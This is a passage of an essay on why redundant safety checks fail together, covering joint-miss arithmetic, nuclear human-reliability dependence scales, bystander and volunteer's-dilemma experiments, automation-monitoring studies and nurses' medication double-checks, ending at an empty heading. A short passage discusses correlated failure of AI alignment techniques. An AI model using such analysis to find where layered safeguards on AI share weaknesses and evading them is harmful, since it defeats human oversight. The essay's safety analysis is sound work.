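# Independent double-checks and diffusion of responsibility: the evidence, and what it means for AI misuse safeguards run by different organizations

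## What makes a second check independent

In a double-check, a second person or organization verifies what a first has done or approved. On a hospital ward, one nurse draws a drug into a syringe, and a colleague compares the drug, the dose and the patient's name with the prescription before the injection. Airlines have one pilot monitor the other, nuclear plants send a second worker to check valves that a first has set, and AI companies place several safeguards between a malicious user and a dangerous answer. Engineers call the general method redundancy, meaning the use of more than one person, device or organization for the same protective job. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines, was probably the first to recommend using two computers, by which he meant people,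 for one calculation.

The value of a second check depends on how often the second checker catches errors that the first has let through. This rate can differ greatly from the rate at which the second checker catches errors in general, which is easier to measure and therefore tempting to use instead.

### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose that each of two nurses overlooks 20% of wrong syringes. That share is the nurse's miss rate (20% is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic, though randomised trials have measured real ones). Out of 1,000 wrong syringes the first nurse passes 200. If the second nurse is as likely to miss one of those 200 as any other wrong syringe, 40 get through, and the pair misses 4%. Multiplying 20% by 20% stands or falls with that "if". The rule that holds without any assumption is:

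joint miss rate = first miss rate × conditional miss rate

The conditional miss rate is the share of errors missed by the first check that the second check also misses. Suppose two nurses each miss 20% of errors when tested alone. If the conditional miss rate is also 20%, the pair misses 4% of errors. If it is 60%, the pair misses 12%. If it is 100%, the pair misses 20%, so the second nurse adds nothing. Two checks are dependent when one's failure makes the other's more likely, and testing the checkers separately cannot reveal this.

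The word "independent" causes trouble here because it has two meanings. Under a workplace rule, a person makes an independent check without knowing the first checker's answer and with as much effort as if no one else were checking. In probability theory, two checks are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Littlewood and colleagues complain of the "profligate way" in which writers on fault-tolerant software use the term. A hospital can achieve the workplace kind of independence by writing and enforcing a rule, but the checks may still not be statistically independent.

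### Errors that are hard for everyone

Suppose two nurses work in separate rooms and never speak. Half of the wrong syringes are easy to spot, and neither nurse ever misses one. The other half are hard, perhaps because two drugs have nearly identical labels, and each nurse misses 40% of them. Each nurse's overall miss rate is still 20%. But together they miss 16% of the hard half (40% of 40%), which is 8% of all the errors, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. This happens even though neither nurse has slackened or influenced the other. The errors that got past the first nurse are all hard ones, so the second nurse is less likely to catch them than the ward's errors in general.

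Let *d* be the chance that a checker misses a particular error, where *d* varies from error to error. If two equally good checkers work apart, the chance that both miss an error is the average of *d*², which equals the square of the average of *d* plus the variance of *d*. In the syringe example, the squared average and the variance are each 0.04, so the pair misses 8% of errors. If all errors were equally hard to catch, the variance would be zero and the pair would miss 4%. If a fifth of the errors were invisible to everyone and the rest obvious, the variance would be 0.16 and the pair would miss 20%, the same as one nurse alone.

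This result comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs even if the teams never talk to each other. Builders of critical systems had hoped that separate development would prevent this. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* presents their model as the first major breakthrough in the field. In the model, some inputs are harder to handle than others, so the versions cannot fail independently, and the problem gets worse the more the difficulty varies. Applying the model to nurses is an inference, but an easy one, because the algebra doesn't depend on the checkers being programs.

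One remedy is for the second checker to use a different method. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller) extended the model to versions developed by diverse methods, and showed that this diversity lowers the chance of several versions failing together. In the syringe example, suppose the second nurse scans a barcode and catches every look-alike label, but misses 40% of the errors that the first nurse finds easy. Each nurse still misses 20% of errors overall, but together they miss none. Real checks will rarely complement each other this well, but the example shows that the joint miss rate can fall below 4%, and that a mediocre second check that misses different errors can help more than a good one that repeats the first.

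However, separation has drawbacks. Airbus used separately written software on several of its airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that it would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues, who report both decisions, found too little public data to tell whether diverse versions improved reliability more than the same effort spent in other ways. They also report a case in which identical copies worked well. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software loosely in step and tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused, because many faults cause a failure only in a temporary state that one machine is in and the other is not. Some human misses presumably also depend on a temporary state. For example, a nurse distracted by a ringing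 telephone can miss an easy error that a colleague with identical training would catch.

### When the first checker steers the second

So far, the second nurse has not known the first nurse's answer. On a busy ward, though, the first nurse may well hold out the syringe and say what is in it. The second nurse then makes a primed check, which is a check made after the first checker has shared information that may steer the answer.

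In the 1980 draft of a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Swain and Guttmann, two specialists in human error, describe a factory inspection that was not independent in practice. At one stage of assembly, a worker had to tighten a part to a set torque. An inspector had to look up the right value in his own written procedures and then watch the meter over the worker's shoulder. Instead, the worker called over a friend who was an inspector, and the friend asked him what the torque was supposed to be. The worker told him, then pulled on the wrench while looking back at the inspector instead of at the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. Done as written, the inspection would catch 90% of wrong settings. Swain and Guttmann judged that in practice it amounted to one person working without any check, so an analyst who assumed that rate would underestimate the joint failure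 rate by a factor of ten.

A monitor can be primed without being told anything. One who believes that a colleague does reliable work expects to find it correct, and Swain and Guttmann note that such a monitor will often miss an error in plain view. They also describe the reverse, where a supervisor checks a novice's work with extra care. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) calls the general case negative dependence, meaning that one error makes a later success more likely. This would push the joint miss rate below the product of the individual miss rates, and a manager who wants a second check to be worth doing might try to encourage it. The NRC handbook leaves negative dependence out of its formulas on the grounds that people in a nuclear plant usually cooperate and that cases of it are relatively rare.

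### When each checker relies on the other

Two nurses can also do worse together because each knows about the other. In what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, each party feels less obliged to act when others could act too. A nurse who notices something odd about a label may let it go because a colleague will also look at it. In social loafing, people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task done alone. This can happen even when a nurse accepts that the check is their job but reads the label faster.

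If slackening raises both nurses' miss rates from 20% to 30% and their misses stay independent, the pair misses 9% of errors. That is more than double the 4% the ward may be counting on, but less than half of what one careful nurse would miss alone. Slackening by itself cancels the pair's whole advantage over that nurse only when each miss rate reaches about 45%, the square root of 0.20. Less slackening is enough if some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose again that half the errors are easy and never missed. The pair then misses 20% of all errors when each nurse misses 63% of the hard half, which is an overall miss rate of only 32% for each nurse.

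Swain and Guttmann rejected the stronger claim that a worker who expects a check becomes so careless that the plant would be safer without the checker. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the worker would have to make more than ten times as many for the pair to do worse than the worker alone, and Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied. That seems right for a checker who catches 90%. But in the same chapter they estimated that a teammate who reads out the instructions and also acts as checker misses half of the errors. For such a pair, doubling the worker's error rate would cancel the gain.

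### Five levels of dependence

Analysts seldom have the data to estimate the conditional miss rate, so the NRC handbook provides a scale with five levels of dependence. In the table, *p* is the rate at which the second checker would miss errors if the first checker's failure made no difference. The last two columns apply the formulas to two checkers who each miss 20% of errors.

| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | With *p* = 0.20 | Joint miss rate |
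|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

All five levels use the same formula for the conditional miss rate, *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, with different values of *a*: 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The two nurses were in separate rooms and never spoke, yet their conditional miss rate of 40% gives an *a* of 0.25, between moderate and high dependence.

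Low dependence looks harmless in the table because the checkers there are poor. If two checkers each miss only one error in a thousand, low dependence raises the conditional miss rate from 0.1% to about 5%, which makes the joint miss rate about fifty times what it would be if the checkers were independent. The better the individual checks, the more of the remaining risk comes from what they have in common.

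Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction shows high dependence and is likely to repeat any slip. Adding from the bottom up reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it, because a 3 that looks like an 8 can be misread in either direction. If the person waits a day, the second addition is practically independent of the first. But a misreading of an ambiguous instruction will probably persist after the wait, so for that kind of error they would assume high or complete dependence. The same pair of checks can therefore be independent for one kind of error and nearly useless for another. When different people do the tasks, Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence the closer the tasks are in time and space and the more similar the workers are in status, training and responsibility.

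These numbers are based on judgment rather than measurement. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and chose them because they led to believable answers. They had tried evenly spaced weights of a quarter, a half and three quarters, but dropped them because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it produced joint error rates too small to be believable. Their reasons for using some scale of this kind are better than their reasons for choosing these particular fractions. Squaring one person's error rate to get the rate for two assumes zero dependence, which they considered "most unusual". They thought complete dependence between two people was unusual too, though less so.

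Swain and Guttmann had one experiment on repeated inspection to draw on, by Harris and Chaney (1969). Experienced inspectors of electronic assemblies found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two, and they found almost nothing new after the sixth. If those are shares of all the defects, the second inspection missed about 73% of what the first had left. It would have missed 55% if the two were independent. That corresponds to an *a* of roughly 0.4, again between moderate and high dependence. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so it seems likelier that the remaining defects were hard to see than that the inspectors had stopped trying. For routine work in a plant, Swain and Guttmann expected later checkers to be less keen. They recommended assuming high dependence between successive checkers and giving no credit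 for a third.

Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades (THERP is the handbook's method). Yang and Park rearranged the formula to calculate *a* from counts of failures, and applied it to students operating a simplified simulator of a nuclear plant. In the eight pairs of actions they list, *a* ranges from about 20% to 100%, which suggests that no single level fits all pairs. The individual estimates are weak evidence, because each rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs, every listed pair has at least one joint failure, and the basic error rate is an assumed 0.1%. The estimates also concern two successive actions by one operator, rather than one person checking another. In a newer NRC model, published in 2021, the analyst asks how a first failure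 changes the context of the next action, which is closer to the question that matters for a second nurse.

### Weaknesses that lie behind several checks at once

Two checks can also depend on each other because of a decision someone made long before either of them. The standard account comes from the psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) divides the human failures that contribute to accidents into active failures and what Reason then called latent failures. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually by someone at the front line, such as a pilot, train driver or control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action, most likely by a designer, manager or regulator, whose harmful effects lie dormant until they combine with a local trigger to breach the system's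 defences.

On the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, Reason later changed the term to latent condition, because a decision can create a weakness without being an error. A latent condition is a weakness built in by design, management or policy that does no visible harm until other failures expose it. A ward with too few nurses on the night shift has a latent condition, as did the US forces whose fighters shot down two US Army helicopters in 1994.

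In support, Reason cited an industry analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance and 33% to deficient design. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Such percentages are partly a matter of convention, because investigators decide how far back to trace a cause. However the causes are counted, latent conditions still matter for double-checks. Understaffing hurries both nurses and a confusing label misleads both, so one latent condition makes both more likely to miss an error in the same syringe.

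The Swiss cheese model is the famous image of layered safeguards. Each slice is one safeguard in a series, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard pass through every slice. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's history. Wreathall drew the overlapping planes in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, suggested the comparison to cheese in the early 1990s, and the version most people know appeared in a medical journal in 2000.

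Safeguards drawn as separate slices in the Swiss cheese model can fail together, so multiplying their miss rates can make the combined risk look too small. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected in 2011 that the model assumes independent barriers and leaves it partly to chance whether the holes align. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, contains a similar warning with an example from surgery. Three safeguards keep a surgeon from operating on the wrong side of the body: labels on the X-ray films, a mark the surgeon makes on the skin when first meeting the patient, and a last look at the records and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail at once. A hurried technician mislabels the film, the patient is unconscious and gets no mark, and the surgeon first meets the patient on the operating table.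 According to the AHRQ entry, holes in health care line up distressingly often, and more often than they would if they were independent.

As a criticism of Reason himself, this goes too far. His 1990 paper traces latent failures to senior decision makers and follows their effects down through the organization, so the holes in his account often have a common origin. A 1993 version of the diagram also has an arrow showing management's direct influence on the defences, which the Swiss cheese picture leaves out. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the simple picture as a device that helps people from different professions talk about the same accident, and they quote Reason as saying he never meant it as a scientific model. They also report a 2005 survey that gives some reason to worry about how the picture is used. Health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model mostly understood that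 a slice was a barrier and a hole a failure, but only half read the arrow through the holes as a path towards an accident, and few thought of adding a barrier as a way to improve safety. The survey had no question about whether the holes were independent, so we don't know how many readers wrongly assume they are.

Wrongly assuming that checks are independent matters more as the number of checks grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques for an AI system, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai then compared seven actual techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions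 that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of those conditions could defeat several techniques. They reasoned from how each technique works, without failure rates from which to calculate how often the techniques would fail together.

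## Experiments on people who share a task

The first famous experiments on whether people do less when someone else could do the job dealt with emergencies rather than checks. In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had intervened or called the police. Researchers later found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story had already led two psychologists, John Darley and Bibb Latané, to ask whether witnesses might fail to act because others were present.

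### The staged seizure

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each subject, a New York University student, alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The experimenter explained that several students would discuss their personal problems over an intercom, that he would not be listening, and that only one microphone would work at a time. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent. All the voices except the subject's were recordings. Some subjects believed that they alone could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four more students were also listening but had no way to find out what those students were doing.

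| Witnesses, including the subject | Subjects | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Chance that at least one witness reports (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 84% |

The last column is calculated, because each session had only one real subject. If *n* witnesses act independently and each reports with probability *P*, the probability that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. On these figures, extra witnesses do not make a timely report more likely. A lone witness failed to report in time in 15% of cases, and a witness who believed there was one other failed in 38%. A pair loses its whole advantage over a lone witness when each member's failure rate rises to the square root of the lone witness's rate, which here is about 39%.

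The close agreement between the three group sizes is partly luck. Only four of the 13 subjects who believed there were four other witnesses reported in time. A 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 9% to 61%, so the true chance that at least one of five witnesses would report could lie anywhere between 38% and 99%. The comparison also depends on timing. Darley and Latané did the same kind of calculation and found that 45 seconds into the fit, a lone witness had helped about half the time and groups of five not at all. After the first minute, the chance of help was high for every group size. By the end of the six minutes allowed, every lone witness had reported, as had 62% of those who believed there were four others.

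The subjects who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these subjects had never decided against helping and were still torn when the time ran out. They suggested three reasons why the presence of other witnesses could make a person less likely to help: each witness bears less of the responsibility, can expect less of the blame, and can suppose that somebody has already gone for help. Subjects said afterwards that they had been aware of the other listeners but had not been influenced by them. The comparison between groups showed otherwise, which is a reason to distrust checkers who report that a colleague's presence doesn't affect their work.

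### Where the effect shrinks

Later experiments confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, and showed that the size of the effect depends heavily on the situation. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous, and when the perpetrator was present. Fischer and colleagues argue that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and that they can welcome other bystanders as physical support.

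In an earlier experiment by Fischer and other colleagues, participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two witnesses each helped 6% of the time, independently of each other, the woman would get help in only 12% of cases, compared with 50% for a witness alone. If each helped 40% of the time, she would get help in 64% of cases, compared with 44%. Most errors that a double-check should catch are more like the first case than the second, because an error such as a wrong dose in a syringe is not obvious, and a checker who suspects one risks looking foolish.

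Victims can still get help even when each bystander is less likely to act. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) analysed street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, for example by calming or blocking an aggressor or consoling a victim. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%.

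The recordings refute the popular lesson of the Genovese story, that a crowd leaves a victim helpless. They don't refute the bystander effect, because they don't show what the same people would have done alone. They are also correlational, and they come from city centres with many bars and restaurants. Philpot and colleagues also cite Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments, which found that larger groups gave more help even when bystanders were in separate places and only knew of each other. Darley and Latané used this arrangement, so the flat 85% in their data is probably not a general rule.

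### The volunteer's dilemma

Incentives alone may lead people to hold back, even if they are neither lazy nor confused. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which this happens and linked it to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility. Each of *n* parties decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. Each party that acts loses *c*. Everyone gains *b*, which is larger than *c*, if at least one party acts, and nothing otherwise.

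A party on its own always acts, since *b* − *c* is better than nothing. When there are several parties, each would prefer that another act. If exactly one acts, none has a reason to change its choice, but parties who cannot communicate cannot agree on which one it should be. The usual solution is therefore the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every party acts with the same probability and none can do better by changing its own probability.

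Let *q* be the probability that a party does not act. Acting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Not acting yields *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 parties acts, which has probability 1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹. A party is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two options are equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), and therefore *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*

So the probability that all the *others* fail to act is always *c*/*b*, however many others there are. If they were more reliable than that, it would pay to leave the job to them, and if they were less reliable it would pay to act. Multiplying by *q* once more gives the probability that nobody acts at all:

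*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

Suppose that acting costs a tenth of what it gains, so that *c*/*b* is 0.1.

| Parties | Each party fails to act | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

As the number of parties grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 10%. Each party's expected gain stays at *b* − *c*, the same as it would get by doing the job itself. The parties all want the same outcome, understand the situation perfectly and dislike the cost no more than a lone party would, so none of them is lazy in any ordinary sense.

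When the game is applied to a double-check, acting means checking with full care, and the cost is the time and attention this takes from other work. The benefit depends on the chance that there is an error to find. If one syringe in a thousand is wrong, a careful check gains on average only a thousandth of what catching an error is worth. This makes *c*/*b* much larger than in an emergency that everyone can hear. The game also assumes that one action always succeeds, but even a careful nurse misses some errors.

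When people play the game for real money, small groups can behave much as the theory predicts, but large groups do considerably better than predicted. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people decide once whether to volunteer, in groups of between 3 and about 100. Each member gained 10 euros if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. In groups of three at the lower cost, 31% of people volunteered, close to the predicted rate of about 30%, and a third of the groups had no volunteer. In the group of about 100 at the same cost, 21% volunteered, although the theory predicts fewer than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have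 no volunteer, which contradicts the theory.

One likely reason is that people differ in their willingness to help. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, ran a game with 80 subjects in which a "victim" lost a point every second, for up to 20 seconds, until a bystander gave up four points to stop the loss. A lone bystander chose to help immediately in 61% of decisions. With two bystanders the share fell to 18%, and with four to 11%. Yet victims got help 75% of the time with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four. Most bystanders in groups had postponed their help in case someone else stepped in first. About 30% of subjects never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people.

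This is encouraging for emergencies, but less so for double-checks. In Campos-Mercade's game, a bystander who waited for someone else to help could still step in if nobody did, because the game went on and the victim's need remained plain. A nurse who reads a label quickly, trusting a colleague to read it properly, gets no signal that the colleague has done the same. Even a nurse who would have checked properly if nobody else did doesn't find out that this was needed, and the injection goes ahead.

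### Pairs who monitor a machine

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have studied this problem directly with tasks in which people must do some work to find out whether anything is wrong. Their experiments simulate the control room of a chemical plant, where an automated system runs part of the process and an operator is supposed to check its decisions.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 36 people, nearly all of them students, worked on three tasks at once. They calculated and ordered supplies of chemicals, opened and closed valves to exchange coolant, and monitored a display on which an automated system showed its diagnosis of one reaction chamber after another and what it would do. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure, and compare them with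 the diagnosis. If they did nothing for five seconds, the next chamber appeared and they could no longer check the previous one.

Some participants did all three tasks alone. The others learned that the person at the next workstation would monitor the same automation, but each remained solely responsible for the other two tasks. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk. The experimenters would evaluate only the team's monitoring, and if one partner detected a failure, the detection would count for both.

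People working alone fully verified an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses, or 78%, in about 48 minutes. People with a partner each verified 85, or 59%. Between them, the two members of a pair verified 125 different diagnoses, or 87%, which was not significantly more than the 112 verified by a person working alone (*p* = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the entire benefit of a second person.

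The averages don't quite support that. A result that fails to reach significance with 36 people is weak evidence that there was no gain, and pairs left fewer diagnoses completely unverified, 19 compared with 32 for a lone worker. Two people who each worked as carefully as a lone worker, and whose omissions were independent, would have left about 7, so the pairs kept roughly half of the gain that independence would have given them. The trend over time is more worrying. Lone workers verified slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners verified slightly less. The pairs' lead was clearest in the first two of twelve blocks and almost disappeared in most of the later ones.

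The participants may well have been sensible rather than idle, since they had two other tasks that nobody else would do, and the rules allowed a partner's work to stand in for theirs on the third. They did not report being less motivated than those who worked alone. The automation never failed during the session, so the experiment measured how often people checked it but not whether they would have caught a failure. An earlier Berlin experiment with 46 people, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), tested both. Those with a partner cross-checked less and were also more likely to miss an unexpected failure.

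The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also measured detection. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together found no more failures than one person working alone. Other research similarly found that two-person crews using an automated aid did no better than individuals.

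A pair can still find more failures than a lone worker even if each partner finds 25% fewer than they would alone. If a lone worker finds 60% of failures, each partner finds 45%, and two independent partners would together find about 70%. The pair loses its advantage only when a lone worker finds at least 89%, because a second person then has few failures left to find. If lone workers find less than that and pairs still do no better, loafing alone cannot explain the result. Either the partners also tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect the remaining gain.

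### Why individual feedback helps

The 2018 experiments also included people who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They cross-checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. The other pairs did the same work and also knew that someone else was doing it, but did not expect individual feedback. Manzey and colleagues had already found in 2013 that expecting such feedback reduced loafing.

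The Berlin researchers use an account by the psychologists Karau and Williams, in which people put effort into a shared task to the extent that they expect the effort to bring about something they value. Under a team score, careful checking changes the result only when the partner has missed something, so the partner's work is a substitute for one's own. With individual feedback, careful checking also earns a good personal result, which nobody else can supply.

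The same result follows from the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that anyone who acts gains a personal reward *g*, regardless of what the others do. The net cost of acting is then *c* − *g*, which replaces *c* in the formulas. If *g* is half of *c* in the earlier example, the chance that none of the five parties acts falls from 5.6% to 2.4%. If *g* exceeds *c*, everyone acts.

Some people apparently feel such a reward without any prompting. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave 10 dollars to all but one member of each group. Those who were paid could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the member left out would receive most of 10 dollars too. When giving cost one dollar and donors stayed anonymous, 22% of subjects wanted to be the one who gave, even though someone else might have done it. The share was 36% when the experimenters named donors to the room. At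 four dollars, the shares were 15% and 19%. Public recognition therefore seems to help when giving costs little, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Individual feedback is harder to provide in a workplace than in a laboratory. The Berlin researchers built the failures into the simulation and knew who had missed them, but managers at a hospital or chemical plant don't know about errors that both checkers missed. They can count how often each person opens the relevant readings, or run seeded tests, in which a manager inserts a known error to see whether the checkers catch it. The experiments also lasted only one session, and participants had only to expect feedback, so the results don't show whether people would keep up the effort for months, especially if the promised feedback turned out to be rare or had no consequences.

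### A robot as the first inspector

The partners in the plant simulation checked at the same time, but in many real double-checks the second person sees what the first has done. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reports another experiment from the Technical University of Berlin, in which a robot checked first. Reynolds (2023), in *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off*, describes how 42 students searched blurred pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Students had to move a tool over each area to sharpen it, which let the researchers record where they had looked. Some students worked alone, while others had to double-check boards on which a robot had left red marks near possible defects.

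Students working alone missed about 20% of the defects, and those who worked after the robot missed about 40%. If the defects that students overlooked were mainly ones the robot had left unmarked, as seems likely, the 40% is close to a conditional miss rate, meaning the share of defects missed by the robot that the students also missed.

Both groups spent a similar amount of time searching and uncovered a similar area of the boards. They also reported equal effort and an equal sense of responsibility for the task. The researchers suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects without fully processing what they saw. If that is right, counting clicks, as in the 2016 experiment, can underestimate loafing. An employer who logs whether a second checker opened a file, and for how long, could miss that the check had lost much of its value.

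It is less clear that the robot's presence made people loaf. The students may instead have shown automation bias, the tendency to rely on what a machine flags, or fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. The red marks could also have drawn their eyes away from the rest of the board. A comparison with a human first inspector who left the same marks would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment compared the robot's partners only with people working alone. The students also saw the robot's work without working with it directly. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* quotes Cymek, the lead researcher, as calling the laboratory setting the main limitation. The researchers also note that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know that someone is watching them. The same article quotes a warning that the loss of motivation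 is much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback. This is plausible, but a short experiment cannot show it.

### Checking together or apart

If seeing another checker's work can make people less attentive, keeping the checkers apart might help. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. In the study, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes on a rail control simulation. Their main job was to identify trains on the wrong route, and pairs who double-checked independently did this more accurately than pairs who double-checked collaboratively.

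Partners who check together can prime each other, and each can also leave more of the work to the other. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these two effects. Either way, the result favours checking separately, even though partners then lose whatever they might gain from discussing a difficult case.

McMullan and colleagues also varied the kind of checking. In some tasks participants only had to match pieces of information, and in others they had to analyse and combine them. They were more accurate at matching. Interruptions made no detectable difference to performance, which is surprising because people often blame them for errors at work. However, half an hour in a simulator may not reproduce the interruptions of a real control room. Because the experiment compared two forms of double-check, it shows which worked better, but not how much either improves on one person working alone.

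## Nurses double-checking medicines on hospital wards

Pairs in the rail simulation did better when they checked separately, and policy at a children's hospital in Sydney required nurses to do the same. For most medicines, a second nurse had to verify the prescription, the dose for the child's weight, any calculation, the prepared drug and the child's identity. Neither nurse was supposed to tell the other anything about the medicine before or during the check. A team led by Johanna Westbrook, a professor at Macquarie University, observed what nurses did on the wards and published its results in 2021. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) cites these results to argue for ending mandatory double-checks.

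### What the observers in Sydney recorded

Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards over 22 weeks in 2016. The observers recorded each drug, its strength, dose and route, and how the nurses checked it, but they did not see the children's medication charts. Afterwards, a reviewer compared the records with the charts to find errors, without knowing which doses nurses had double-checked. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules for giving medicines counted as an error, except giving a dose at the wrong time.

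Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The observers counted a check as primed if one nurse gave the other information at any step. The nurses nearly always followed the rule that a second nurse must check, but hardly ever the rule that the two must work independently. They knew observers were watching, which usually encourages people to follow rules, so independent checks may be even rarer on an ordinary day.

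The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses that nurses had double-checked and 71 per 100 that they had not. After the team adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and settings, the odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). That difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in the errors' potential severity.

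### How much the null result can show

These figures provide almost no evidence about independent checks, because only 36 checks were independent and the team had to combine them with the primed ones. The result is effectively that primed checks made no detectable difference.

Even for primed checks, the result doesn't rule out a useful benefit. If 71% of doses without a double-check contained an error, the confidence interval puts the rate with a primed check between about 61% and 75%, so these checks could have prevented one error in seven without the study detecting it. The interval is wide partly because the comparison group had only 231 doses. Some of those doses had received part of a double-check, because the team counted incomplete checks (104 in the whole study) as no check.

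The nurses also chose which required checks to skip. In Dutch interviews covered by the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nurses said they deliberately skipped checks when the risk seemed low or when they felt confident. If the Sydney nurses did the same, the unchecked doses were easier to get right anyway, which would hide some of the benefit of checking the others. The statistical adjustment can't fully correct for this, because the observers couldn't record how confident a nurse felt.

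The reviewer could count only errors that reached a child, so a wrong dose that the second nurse spotted and the first corrected did not appear in the figures. Equal error rates could therefore mean that the second nurses caught very little, or that the first nurses prepared medicines less carefully because they expected a check. Many errors may also have happened after the check, such as giving an injection too fast. The study does not report a conditional miss rate, which would help separate these explanations.

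### When nurses chose to double-check

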